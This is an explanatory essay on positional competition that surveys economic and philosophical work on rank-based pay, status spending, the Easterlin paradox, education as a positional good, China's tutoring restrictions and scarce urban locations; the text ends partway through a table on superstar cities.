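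Lazear and Rosen argue that competition between employers keeps the pay gap between ranks from growing too large. An employer whose gap leads workers to invest too much will lose them to one with a smaller gap, where their investment falls by more than the value of their output. Paying by rank makes most sense when it is easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. That may be why sales staff are often paid by what they sell, while executives compete for promotion. Paying by rank could also explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not. The prospect of that salary gives everyone lower down a reason to work.

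How much effort a contest wastes depends on how much that effort is worth to other people. A charity raffle has the same mathematics as Tullock's contest, but none of the ticket money is wasted because the charity receives it. If ten companies lobby for a licence that the government will give to one of them anyway, nearly all their spending may be waste. Sport is closer to the raffle, because spectators enjoy fast runners and close finishes, including the efforts of those who lose. In a patent race, the winner's work leads to an invention, but much of the losers' work may duplicate it, so the race is worthwhile only if the benefit of getting the invention sooner, or getting a better one, outweighs the duplicated work.

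With ten rivals and a prize of 100, total spending is 90. If the effort has no other use, the contest leaves a net value of 10. If every 1 spent also produces 0.50 for somebody else, the net value is 55. If every 1 spent produces more than 1 for somebody else, the contest creates more value than it uses up.

### Does competition pick the right people?

Defenders of competition for places say it also puts the best candidates in them. The simple Tullock model cannot show this benefit, because it assumes that all rivals are equal and the prize is worth the same whoever wins. But patients, for example, care a great deal about who gets a surgeon's post.

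Better selection justifies a contest only if it is worth more than the effort the contest takes. Suppose ten people apply for a post, and the best of them would do work worth 30 more than the work of someone chosen at random. A test that reliably finds the best applicant and takes effort worth 2 from each person is worth holding, because the total effort is worth only 20. If the same result took effort worth 90, the effort would outweigh the benefit. Extra effort improves selection only when it makes the ranking more accurate.

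Large differences in ability can reduce both the waste and the motivation. Weaker contestants often give up when they face a much stronger one, who can then win without trying hard. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a contest among schoolchildren in which extra training for disadvantaged children raised overall performance and led to a more even mix of winners. Lazear and Rosen found that when workers differ in ability, the less able try to enter firms meant for the more able, so contests alone do not sort people correctly.

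The argument that competition motivates people is strongest when whoever organizes the contest is also harmed by excessive effort. In Lazear and Rosen's model, for example, employers lose workers to firms with a smaller salary gap. But an employer who asks for one more qualification is harmed little by the extra effort, since most of the people who spend years getting it will never work there.

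## How much do people care about rank, and does it cancel the gains from growth?

Job applicants have to compete when good posts are few, whether or not they care about status. But Frank's theory of comparative goods, such as houses and cars, depends on how much people care about how theirs compare with other people's. Growth can give everyone more of what they want from these goods if people care little about the comparison, but a general rise in incomes makes no one better off if that is all they care about.

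### Why a larger house can make the neighbours worse off

A family that builds a larger house changes what its neighbours consider adequate. The neighbours become less satisfied with their own houses, even though these are the same size as before. This is Frank's main example of a positional externality.

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank offers two thought experiments. In the first, people choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 square feet, and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most say they would take the smaller house. In the second, they choose between four weeks' holiday a year where others have six, and two weeks where others have one. Most take the four weeks. Frank concludes that people compare their houses with others' more than they compare their holidays, and that this difference leads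 them to spend too much on housing and take too little leisure.

For example, two neighbouring families each decide whether to work longer hours to pay for a house extension. The extension is worth 6 to a family for its own sake, and the lost leisure is worth 10. Having the larger of the two houses is worth a further 5, and having the smaller one is worth −5. The table gives one family's result.

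| | The neighbours build | The neighbours do not build |
|---|---|---|
| The family builds | −4 | +1 |
| The family does not build | −5 | 0 |

Whatever the neighbours do, the family does better by building. Both families therefore build, and each ends up at −4 when it could have had 0.

If the families compared leisure as keenly as houses, having more free time than the neighbours would be worth 5 and having less would be worth −5. A family that built alone would gain 5 on houses but lose 5 on leisure, leaving it at −4, so neither family would build. Frank applies the same reasoning to military arms races, arguing that countries overspend on weapons because falling behind in weapons is more dangerous than falling behind in consumption.

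The effect can also pass down the income scale. When top earners build larger houses, people just below them come to want larger houses too, and so on. Frank calls this an expenditure cascade. By Frank's figures, income growth since 1979 would have let the top 1 per cent of American earners spend about three times as much, and the median earner only about 15 per cent more. Yet the median newly built house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict. Frank adds that house prices, bankruptcies, divorces and commuting times are higher in American counties with more unequal earnings.

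These patterns fit a cascade but do not establish one. Buyers of new houses may be richer than the median earner, and easier mortgages could also have made houses larger.

### What people say they would choose

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway offered people choices like Frank's in two surveys. The second, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005), asked respondents to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. The question stated that prices were the same in both cases, according to a reader who quoted it on the blog Overcoming Bias. A third of respondents chose the $50,000, although it would buy half as much. When all the amounts were four times as large, 48 per cent chose the lower income and higher rank.

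The economist Robin Hanson complained that Frank's book *Luxury Fever* offered no evidence that the spending Frank wanted to tax was more about status than the spending he wanted to encourage. Hanson later found four surveys that offered some, and listed their results in a post called *Mea Culpa*. In Solnick and Hemenway's first survey, from 1998, physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the goods for which people cared most about how they compared with others, and holiday time was the one for which they cared least. In their second, health and safety were among the goods for which people cared least about this. A survey of a random sample of Swedes found that people cared strongly about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not about how their leisure or car safety did.

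Alpizar and colleagues (2005), in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, found that comparison with what others have matters more for houses and cars than for holidays and insurance, but matters considerably for these too. They attributed about 45 per cent of the benefit of a higher income to the rise in income relative to other people's.

A larger and more recent experiment, *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025), gives a lower figure. In it, 4,934 Americans made 23,334 choices between imaginary situations that differed in the participant's own income, the average income in the country, and what other people believed the participant earned. On average, participants would give up 0.164 per cent of their own income to lower the average income by 1 per cent, and 0.259 per cent to make others believe they earned 1 per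 cent more.

If everyone's income rises by 1 per cent, the rise in other people's incomes cancels about a sixth of each person's own gain. Bottan and colleagues also estimate that people care at most 19 per cent as much about privately knowing they are richer than others as about having others see it. The results differed for grades and car safety. Participants wanted their peers to get better grades rather than worse ones, although they also wanted others to think highly of their own. They cared somewhat about how safe others thought their car was, but showed no sign of wanting it to be safer than other people's.

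These figures depend on how the researchers asked. When participants stated their own preferences, they said on average that they would rather others think them poorer. The researchers suspected that people were hiding their vanity, so they based the figures above on other participants' predictions of what most people would choose, and paid them for correct predictions. The figures are accurate only if people assume that others want what they want themselves. But an earlier survey that Bottan and colleagues cite found that most people think others care more about status than they themselves do. If the participants thought so too, even the estimate of one sixth may be too high.

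People's answers to hypothetical choices also depend on the details given. *Status Buying Responses in a Survey of Students* reports that an overwhelming majority of American undergraduates chose high relative income over high purchasing power, but that this majority disappeared when they learned more about health care and social mobility in the two societies. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people's actual behavior shows an interest in real income, not relative income.

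People do sometimes act on comparisons with others. Frank cites a study in which women whose sister's husband earned more than their own husband were 16 to 25 per cent more likely than other women to seek paid work. Bottan and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to move to places where average income is lower. Neither result measures how much of the benefit of a general rise in incomes such comparisons would cancel.

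### Colleagues, neighbours and lottery winners

Researchers can avoid asking about imaginary choices by looking at how people feel when they learn that others earn more. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, put the salaries of all state employees on a searchable website. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) e-mailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed everyone on those campuses three to ten days later.

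The e-mail raised the share of employees who had used the site from 19 per cent to nearly half. On one campus where the researchers asked, 87 per cent of the new users had looked up colleagues in their own department. Among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job, satisfaction with pay and work fell by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small shift compared with the usual differences between employees. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Nearly all of this came from the lowest-paid quarter in each department. Employees paid more than the median were no more satisfied than before.

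Low-paid employees were not pleased to learn what their colleagues earned. This is evidence against a rival theory that Card and colleagues considered, in which people use colleagues' pay only to predict their own, because the low-paid would then have been pleased at the prospect of a rise. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who had received the e-mail about colleagues' pay were less likely to answer. But an e-mail about top administrators' salaries lowered the response rate by a similar amount, so the news about colleagues' pay was probably not the reason fewer people responded.

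In this experiment, the low-paid lost satisfaction and the high-paid gained none, so the effects on satisfaction did not cancel out, even though rank is constant-sum. The experiment is weaker evidence about status in general, because an employee who learns that a colleague earns more for the same work may object to unfairness and not care about rank. The survey was also taken only a few days later, so it cannot show whether the feeling lasts.

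Erzo Luttmer looked for the same effect among people who live near each other. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) combines two waves of an American household survey, from 1987–88 and 1992–94, with estimates of average earnings in areas of about 150,000 people. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 7. In the simplest calculation, happiness rose by 0.20 for each unit of log household income and fell by the same amount for each unit of log average local income.

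A doubling adds about 0.69 to a logarithm, so a household's happiness rises by 0.14 points if only its own income doubles and falls by the same amount if only its neighbours' incomes double. If everyone's income doubles, the two effects cancel and nobody is happier. But the estimate for neighbours' income is uncertain, and the true figure could easily be between 0.12 and 0.28. Errors in reported household income would also make a person's own income look less important than it is.

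Luttmer found that having higher-earning neighbours lowered happiness as much among homeowners, who gain when house prices rise, as among renters, who do not, so house prices probably don't explain the effect. The effect was stronger for people who socialized more with their neighbours, and it came mostly from neighbours with the same level of education. This suggests that people were comparing themselves with others like them. In *Increasing Income Inequality, External Habits, and Self-Reported Happiness*, Dynan and Ravina found some evidence that relative income matters much more to people whose group earns above the local average than to those whose group earns below it. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents likewise chose rank more often when the incomes on offer were higher.

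Areas with high earnings differ from other areas in many ways, so lotteries make a cleaner test. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a BMW to ticket holders who live there. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) studied the winners' neighbours and, as Card and colleagues note, found no fall in their happiness. But non-players who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than other non-players. In Canada, Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2020) found that the larger a lottery prize was, the more the winner's close neighbours later borrowed and the more of them went bankrupt.

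The lottery studies support Frank's account of spending better than they support the idea that other people's wealth makes us miserable. People seem to copy visible purchases whether or not they feel worse about their lives. But a lottery prize is a one-time stroke of luck, which people may mind less than a neighbour's steadily higher salary.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not grown steadily happier as the country grew richer. The modern form of the Easterlin paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries whose economies grow faster do not become happier any faster over the long run.

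Easterlin and O'Connor (2022), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, explain the paradox mainly by comparison. People with high incomes are happier because they compare themselves with people who have less. When everyone's income rises, so do the incomes they compare themselves with, and the benefit disappears. Frank (2004), in *How not to buy happiness*, reads the evidence slightly differently, suggesting that more money could have made people happier, but they spent too much of it on things like larger houses and too little on shorter commutes and more time with friends.

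Critics doubt that there is a paradox. In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data from more countries and concluded that happiness does rise with national income, both between countries and over time. Easterlin replied in 2017 that critics mix short-term changes with long-term ones. Happiness falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, so a study that covers only part of a cycle will find that growth and happiness move together even if neither affects the other in the long run. An important case is a group of formerly communist countries where surveys began only after the economy had collapsed, so they recorded the recovery but not the fall.

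According to *Does money and economic growth buy happiness*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, Matthew Killingsworth had 33,000 American adults report their feelings at random moments through an app. Each doubling of income went with about the same gain in wellbeing above $80,000 a year as below it. This is good evidence against the idea that money stops mattering once people are comfortable. It does not settle the Easterlin dispute, because it compares people with different incomes at about the same time, and the richer ones may be happier partly because they have more than others.

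The argument continued in 2026, when three papers approached it in different ways. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used Gallup surveys from 2009 to 2019 in which people in over 150 countries rated their lives from 0 to 10. They found that growth in low-income countries went with higher ratings, whether or not they allowed for differences in health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. They found no significant effect in high-income countries.

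Oparina and colleagues found no significant effect in high-income countries, although their estimate there, controlling only for country and year, was about twice the estimate for the world as a whole. With only 28 such countries and eleven years of data, the margin of error was too wide to rule out either zero or a large benefit. The estimate shrank when they also controlled for the social conditions, but if growth pays for better health care, the smaller estimate leaves out part of growth's effect.

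O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends the paradox and thinks studies of yearly data, like this one, are not enough to test it. O'Connor would estimate each country's long-run trends in income and happiness, then compare the trends. With this method, Easterlin and O'Connor found no significant relationship between the two trends in rich or poor countries. In Nigeria, for example, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

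O'Connor adds that even on the largest of their estimates, one extra percentage point of growth a year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. But a century of such growth would make a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and in the Gallup data, a person with 2.7 times another's income rates their life about 0.4 points higher. A whole point would therefore be more than people seem to gain from outearning others by that much. *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, by the charity Founders Pledge, similarly argues that small gains per person become very large when a whole country enjoys them for decades. It is less clear whether the effect exists at all, since Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates do not clearly differ from zero.

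In the third paper, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) suggest that people change what they mean by a given score on the happiness scale as life around them changes. Suppose someone rates their life 7 in 1980 and 7 again in 1990, but in 1990 they rate their 1980 life as 5. Their score has not changed, but by their own account their life has improved by 2 points. To correct for such shifts, Prati and Senik use old American surveys that asked people about both past and present. By the corrected measure, American wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The correction relies on memory, though, and people may remember the past as worse than it was.

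It remains uncertain whether long-run growth makes rich countries happier. If it does not, the reason need not be that people compare their incomes with those of others. O'Connor also mentions that people get used to higher incomes, and that growth may bring pollution, congestion and weaker social ties. In China, rising unemployment and cuts to the welfare state may have offset the benefits of growth.

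Most of the evidence on comparison itself suggests that other people's gains cancel only part of the benefit of one's own. The survey experiments imply that they cancel between a sixth and a half of it, and only Luttmer's simplest calculation implies that they cancel all of it. In any case, happiness ratings measure how satisfied people are with their lives, and what people are able to do can grow even when their satisfaction does not.

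### Should governments tax the race?

Frank's remedy is a progressive consumption tax. Each household reports its income and how much it saved, then pays tax on the difference, above an allowance, at rates that rise steeply with spending. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), Frank compares the tax to a charge on polluters, who may go on polluting but have to pay for the damage.

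In the example of the two families, a tax of 2 on the extension would stop both from building. A family that built alone would get −1, compared with 0 if it didn't build. If its neighbours built, it would get −6 by building and −5 by not building. Neither family would pay the tax, and each would be 4 better off than without it. Frank argues that a real tax would also raise money for less comparative goods, such as medical research or safety inspections at ports.

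The main moral objection is that envy deserves no weight in policy. The economist Martin Feldstein, whom Luttmer quotes, argued that nobody loses when the rich get richer and nobody else gets poorer, so only "spiteful egalitarians" would object. Luttmer's evidence suggests that such feelings are common, but he accepts that one can still refuse on moral grounds to count them. Frank imagines economists saying that the preferences of sadists should not count either.

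Frank agrees that society should discourage envy, but replies that much of the harm from others' spending is not a matter of feelings. Where good schools are in expensive neighbourhoods, parents must keep up with what others spend on housing or send their children to worse schools. This answers Feldstein, since these parents lose something when others spend more. But it makes the argument one about competition for a fixed supply of places at good schools, which would happen even if nobody minded having a smaller house. Much of the evidence on happiness and relative income then does little to support the tax, because it measures the feelings that Frank has agreed to set aside.

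A second difficulty is that, unlike in the example, the tax might not leave everyone better off. If people care only about their rank, they can all cut back together and keep the same order. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Ed Hopkins studies what happens when they also care how far ahead or behind they are. The best policy for society as a whole can then leave the rich worse off, though perhaps fairly, like a factory that has to pay for polluting a river when nobody upstream pollutes the factory's water.

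People might also compete in ways that no tax on spending can reach. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that someone who could no longer buy a better position might spend more time waxing the car, renovating the house or lifting weights. This would undo part of the benefit, since the tax is meant to give people back some of their free time. It would matter less if each person could find a ranking in which they do well, as some writers hope.

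## Is education a competition for a fixed number of good jobs?

Suppose ten people apply for three good jobs, and employers prefer graduates. If only two of the ten have degrees, both are guaranteed a job. If all ten have degrees, each has a three in ten chance. The same degree is worth less to each holder when more people have one. Tyssedal notes that Hirsch therefore held that expanding education would not make more people well off as long as good jobs stayed scarce.

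Education may affect how many good jobs there are. If ten applicants learn something useful at university, a firm that hires three of them may grow enough to need a fourth. How much everyone can gain from more education depends on how much it makes people more productive rather than only helping them get ahead of one another.

### Signals and skills

According to human capital theory, employers pay graduates more because studying has made them more productive. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that employers might pay graduates more even if they had learned nothing useful, as long as studying is easier for people who were already more productive. A degree then works as a signal, much as late hours do in Akerlof's rat race.

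Suppose quick learners produce 200 over a career and slow learners 100, and employers cannot tell them apart. Suppose also that a year at university adds nothing to what anyone produces, but costs a quick learner 25 and a slow learner 50 in fees, lost pay and effort. Employers offer 200 to anyone who has studied for a required number of years and 100 to everyone else, so the degree is worth getting if it costs less than 100.

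| Years required | Cost to a quick learner | Cost to a slow learner | Who studies | What a quick learner ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | Everyone | 175, until employers notice and cut the pay |
| 3 | 75 | 150 | Quick learners only | 125 |
| 3½ | 87.5 | 175 | Quick learners only | 112.5 |
| 5 | 125 | 250 | Nobody | 100 |

Any requirement between two and four years separates the two groups. If employers ask for three and a half years instead of three, everyone's pay stays the same, but each quick learner is 12.5 worse off and nobody gains. The longer requirement can still persist, because the graduates employers hire turn out to be as productive as expected.

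Suppose a government halves the cost of studying. Three years then cost a slow learner only 75, so slow learners enrol too, and employers can no longer use a three-year degree to tell the two groups apart. To separate them again, employers have to ask for more than four years. The shortest degree that works is now twice as long, so it costs a quick learner as much as before. Any signal loses its use in this way when it becomes easy for everyone to produce, as a polished application letter does once AI can write one for anybody.

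In his lecture notes, *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, David Autor draws from Spence's paper the general lesson that a free market can produce too much information, because what people learn about one another may be worth less to society than it costs to reveal. That information may also be worth more than it costs. In *Priority and Position*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman points out that credentials help employers match people to jobs.

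In a pure human capital model, by contrast, all workers might start by producing 100, with each year of study adding 40 to their output and costing 25. Three years of study then add 120 and cost 75, which leaves a worker 45 better off. That gain is the same whether one person studies or everyone does.

Both theories predict that graduates earn more, so researchers test them where their predictions differ. If employers paid only for what students learn, someone who dropped out a month before the end should earn almost as much as someone who finished. In American data, pay jumps at the point where students usually complete a degree, a pattern economists call the sheepskin effect. The jump suggests signalling, but people who finish may also differ from those who drop out in persistence or health.

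The economists Damon Clark and Paco Martorell got around this problem by comparing students in Texas and Florida who had barely passed the exam required for a high-school diploma with students who had barely failed it. The two groups had nearly the same skills, but those who passed were more likely to have the diploma. The diploma made little difference to their later earnings. This is evidence against it having a large signalling value, though employers may learn more from a university degree.

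Signalling also helps explain why employers ask for degrees for jobs that people without degrees already do. *Dismissed by Degrees*, a 2017 report by Joseph Fuller and Manjari Raman, found that 67 per cent of American advertisements for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a college degree, while only 16 per cent of working production supervisors had one. Part of that gap exists because many of the supervisors started work when fewer people went to college. Some of the jobs may also have become more technical.

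### Does pay follow rank or years?

In Britain, the share of young people going to university roughly doubled between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, yet graduates' pay advantage over other workers did not clearly fall. That advantage can hold steady even when more education produces nothing, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that degrees do more than help people compete for jobs.

In a simple example, ten workers fill ten jobs, of which three pay 60, three pay 40 and four pay 20. Employers give the better-paid jobs to graduates. If three workers are graduates, they earn 60 each and the other seven average about 29, a gap of 31. If six are graduates, they average 50 and the other four earn 20, a gap of 30. The jobs are the same and the gap has barely changed, but three more people have paid for a degree and average pay has fallen in both groups. A steady pay advantage for graduates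 therefore shows that a degree is still worth getting, but not that more degrees have made people better off.

A better test is to measure each person's education both by level or years and by rank among the people they compete with. Sixteen years of schooling might put someone above 90 per cent of their generation in one decade but only 60 per cent in another. Pay should follow years of schooling if it depends on skills learned, and rank if it depends on place in the queue for jobs.

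The sociologist Thijs Bol applied this idea to survey data from 28 countries between 1985 and 2007. *Has education become more positional?* (2015) reports that as education expanded, pay and other rewards of work came to depend more on how workers' education compared with that of others. An earlier Dutch article, *Educational expansion and education as a positional good*, used the same series of surveys for 30 countries. It found that the effect of absolute education level on income stayed about the same, while the effect of relative level grew. Because the data overlap, this result adds more detail than independent support. It suggests that both theories are partly right, because absolute education still affected income.

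These results do not prove that competition for places caused the change. When few people went to university, those who did may have been unusually able or well connected. As more people went, the average graduate would have become less able or less well connected, which alone could have lowered the pay for a given degree. Technology and wage bargaining also changed over those decades.

Rank matters more in some countries than in others. *What makes education positional?* finds that education is more likely to work as a positional good where vocational training is weak. A plumbing certificate shows that its holder can do plumbing, but where schools mostly give general qualifications, employers know less about what applicants can do, and students have more reason to stay a level ahead of one another. The paper finds no convincing evidence that how a country coordinates wages affects the return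 to having more schooling than a job needs.

*When education is positional* examines how the expansion of higher education affected income inequality in about 25 rich countries between 2000 and 2020. At first, more higher education went with less inequality. This effect then weakened and eventually reversed in countries where higher education was positional, which were those with market-oriented welfare states, plus Japan and South Korea. Opening more university places may therefore both train people and narrow income gaps in the early stages, but governments can't count on the gaps continuing to narrow.

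### Does holding back the best educated help anyone else?

If education is a means of competing for jobs, holding back the most educated people might seem to help everyone else. Philosophers call this levelling down. Brighouse and Swift argued in a 2006 paper that it benefits those with less of a positional good "in some respect". Stopping some people from taking doctorates improves the job chances of people with master's degrees, even though it teaches them nothing.

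Tyssedal tests the claim with an example in which ten candidates compete for three attractive jobs, and the three with the most education get them. To add numbers to the example, suppose candidate 1 has ten years of study after school, candidate 2 has nine, and so on down to candidate 10, who has one. Candidates 1 to 3 get the jobs.

Halving everyone's years of education narrows the gaps but keeps the ranking the same, so the same three people are hired. The philosopher Joseph Heath made this point before Tyssedal. Giving everyone only one year removes the ranking. Education then helps nobody get a job, so nobody's education has gained in value, and employers must choose among the ten in some other way. Freiman and Tammy Harel Ben-Shahar had both argued this earlier. However employers choose, only three of the ten get attractive jobs.

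The table adds a case between these two, a six-year limit, which creates a five-way tie at the top. It assumes employers break ties at random.

| Policy | Chance for candidates 1–3 | Chance for candidates 4 and 5 | Chance for candidates 6–10 | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Everyone's years halved | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Limit of six years | 60% | 60% | 0% | 3 |
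| One year for all | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3 |

The last column supports the critics, since levelling down never creates a job. But Brighouse and Swift can defend their view using the other columns. Under the last policy, seven people who had no chance of a good job each have a 30 per cent chance. Tyssedal replies that the possibility of doing better under some other method of selection is too insubstantial to count as a benefit. That seems right if employers turn to interviews or family connections, since the same three candidates may well get the jobs. It seems too strict if employers choose at random, because many people would gladly exchange no chance for a 30 per cent chance.

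Narrowing the gaps in education can also help less educated applicants, if employers do not follow the ranking exactly. Ben-Shahar's *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018) distinguishes ordinal positional goods, for which only the order matters, from cardinal ones, for which the size of the gap also matters. Suppose two applicants have eight and four years of education, and hiring works like Tullock's raffle, with each year as a ticket. The less educated applicant has one chance in three. If a limit on education brings the other applicant down to six years, that chance rises to two in five. Tyssedal's first step is correct for a strict ranking, but real hiring is probably between a ranking and a raffle.

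Freiman mainly objects that education can change the number of jobs. In an example from *Priority and Position*, Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a post at a research institute. Donna then finds a cure for cancer, gets new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one she missed out on. Freiman compares jobs to apples, whose supply is also fixed at any one moment but can grow over time.

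Freiman also cites an estimate that each extra year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to a country's annual growth. If one less year of schooling lowered growth from 3 to 2.42 per cent, a worker who started on $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. This figure depends on the growth estimate, which is hard to establish by comparing countries because growth also helps countries pay for schools.

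Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, accepts that growth can help the less educated but doubts that every advantage of an elite will reach them. The supply of jobs may also stay fixed in practice for the foreseeable future. Brighouse and Swift (2009), in *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, add that highly educated people can serve others but may not do so. Extra education for the children of the well-off could benefit the poorest where taxes and public service spread the gains. But where most new wealth goes to a few high earners, those children may use their advantage against others, as wealthy Londoners do when they buy second homes in rural Wales and drive up prices for local families.

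Brighouse and Swift rank educational equality below two other aims, improving the lives of those with the poorest prospects and protecting close relationships between parents and children, so they do not think governments should level down whenever they can. They would oppose compulsory schooling for 12 hours a day, 50 weeks a year, from the age of two and a half, even if it made education equal. In their view, an unequal system may be the best available but is still unfair, and people should ask why they cannot have its benefits without the unfairness.

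Levelling down education can improve some people's chances of getting a good job at the expense of others', but it cannot put more people into good jobs. By reducing skills, it may also leave fewer good jobs to compete for.

A limit on education could still reduce wasteful positional competition, since all ten candidates could study for a year less and keep the same ranking. That would be a gain if the lost year would have taught them little of use. Freiman expects the competition to move to other areas, such as music, chess or athletics, which probably do less than education to create jobs. In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman adds that limiting what rich families spend on schooling is a worse way to help poorer children than letting some of the benefits of that spending reach them.

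### China's restrictions on tutoring

In July 2021 China tried to limit the competition directly. Its "Double Reduction" policy capped the homework schools could set, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and restricted the hours of the tutoring that remained. The government wanted to ease the burden on children, reduce families' spending, and make education more equal.

Education accounts for 7.9 per cent of household spending in China, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in Japan, Mexico and the United States, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The High Cost of Education in China*. Most of that money goes on costs at school, which a tutoring ban does not affect.

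*The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the ban eliminated more than three million job openings within four months. The education ministry reported that the number of academic tutoring firms had fallen by 94 per cent by June 2022. Researchers disagree about how families responded.

Wei Yi of Peking University used a survey that followed households across 29 provinces from 2017 to 2023. Because of the pandemic, some families in the 2021 round were interviewed that summer and the rest a year later. Wei (2024), in *减负政策的短期效果评估* ("Evaluation of the Short-Term Effects of the Burden-Reduction Policy"), estimates that the policy reduced the share of pupils in academic tutoring by 6 to 8 percentage points. Spending on academic tutoring also fell. The share of pupils receiving it fell from 36.1 per cent in 2017 to 13.5 per cent in 2023, although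 much of that decline came before the policy.

The fall in tutoring was statistically significant only among families between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income, and not among the richest fifth. Pang, Xue and Xiao (2025), in *The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure*, similarly found that academic tutoring fell among families of low and middle social status, but not significantly among those of high status.

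Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, found the opposite for tutoring as a whole. They surveyed families online and measured how strictly each city enforced the policy by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned enforcement. Stricter enforcement was associated with more tutoring, higher spending and more parental time on schoolwork. Parents replaced large classes with individual tutors, who were harder to police.

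Children's results did not change on average. But families in the poorest quarter did not buy more tutoring, and their children's results fell, even though the parents spent much more time helping with schoolwork. Mothers in these families also took on more paid work, and Liu and colleagues think they did so partly to save for tutoring later.

The two sets of findings may be less contradictory than they look. Liu and colleagues compare cities with one another, so their method could miss a fall that happened in all cities at once. Wei compares families before and after the policy, while the pandemic was also disrupting classes. Some tutoring had continued in secret, and parents may not have reported it in either survey.

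Families that saved money on classes may also have spent it on other things. Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026) describes an industry institute's finding that overall family spending on education has moved into the home rather than fallen. Sales of educational devices such as learning tablets doubled from 25.2 billion yuan in 2020 to 51.2 billion in 2023. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, since the pandemic kept children at home and the technology was improving.

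The studies agree more closely about inequality. Whether tutoring fell or rose overall, the richest families kept their tutoring or bought more. A slightly less wealthy family that gave up its tutor may have saved money, but its child still had to compete in the same entrance exams against children who had tutors. The policy restricted one way of competing but did not change the exams or the number of good university places.

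Governments could instead make it matter less who comes out ahead. Cass suggests requiring employers to consider only the qualifications a job needs, or encouraging them to value other kinds of experience. In Sweden, for example, people can rise to high political office through the trade unions. Brighouse and Swift mention narrowing pay differences and sharing interesting work among more jobs. Narrower pay differences would lead people to put less money and effort into competing, as a smaller prize does in Tullock's model, but would also give students less reason to learn useful skills.

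## Can scarce locations and status be made less scarce?

Whether more people can have a scarce good depends on what keeps it scarce. Some limits are arithmetic. Only one runner can win a race, and only a tenth of a population can be in its top tenth. Other limits are physical, such as the length of a coastline. Others are rules that people made and could change, such as a cap on how many students a medical school may admit.

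Several limits can apply to the same good. A seaside town may have little flat land and a ban on buildings of more than three storeys, and only one of its houses can have the best view. Lifting the ban could let more families live there, but still only one of them could have the best view. Taller buildings might also block existing views, which may be why the ban exists.

### How many homes can be near the countryside?

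Hirsch's suburb loses its countryside when builders put another suburb beyond it. We can calculate how much of this loss is unavoidable by counting the homes within a kilometre of the edge of a round city with 1,000 homes per square kilometre.

| Radius of the city | All homes | Homes within 1 km of the countryside | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 79,000 | 28,000 | 36% |
| 10 km | 314,000 | 60,000 | 19% |
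| 20 km | 1,257,000 | 123,000 | 10% |

Each time a city's radius doubles, the number of homes near the countryside also roughly doubles, but the total number of homes quadruples. More families live near fields than before, but they are not the same families, because those who moved to the edge when the city was small now live several kilometres inside it.

The city could also grow upwards. If it built four times as densely inside the original 5 km circle, it would have the same 314,000 homes as the 10 km city, and 113,000 of them would be near the countryside instead of 60,000. But most families would have no garden. The city can offer more of any one attraction by offering less of another, but it cannot give everyone a large garden, nearby fields and a short journey to work.

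### Superstar cities

The same competition takes place between whole cities. *Superstar Cities* (Gyourko, Mayer and Sinai, 2013) studied house prices in 280 American metropolitan areas from 1950 to 2000. After inflation, prices rose by about 3.5 per cent a year in San Francisco and 0.5 per cent in Buffalo, which multiplied them by about 5.7 and 1.3 over the 50 years. Homes in the most expensive cities cost twice the national average in 1950 and four times in 2000.

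Gyourko and colleagues explain this gap without assuming that San Francisco became any more pleasant or productive. Their model has two places. One has unlimited room, so its rent is zero. The other is a town with barriers to building. Each family has an income $w$ and a taste for the town, $c$, between 0 and 1. If pay is the same in both places and the town's rent is $r$, a family chooses the town when

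$$c\,(w-r) \ge (1-c)\,w.$$

The table gives the lowest income at which two kinds of family would choose the town.

| Rent in the town | Keen family (taste 0.75) | Mildly interested family (taste 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
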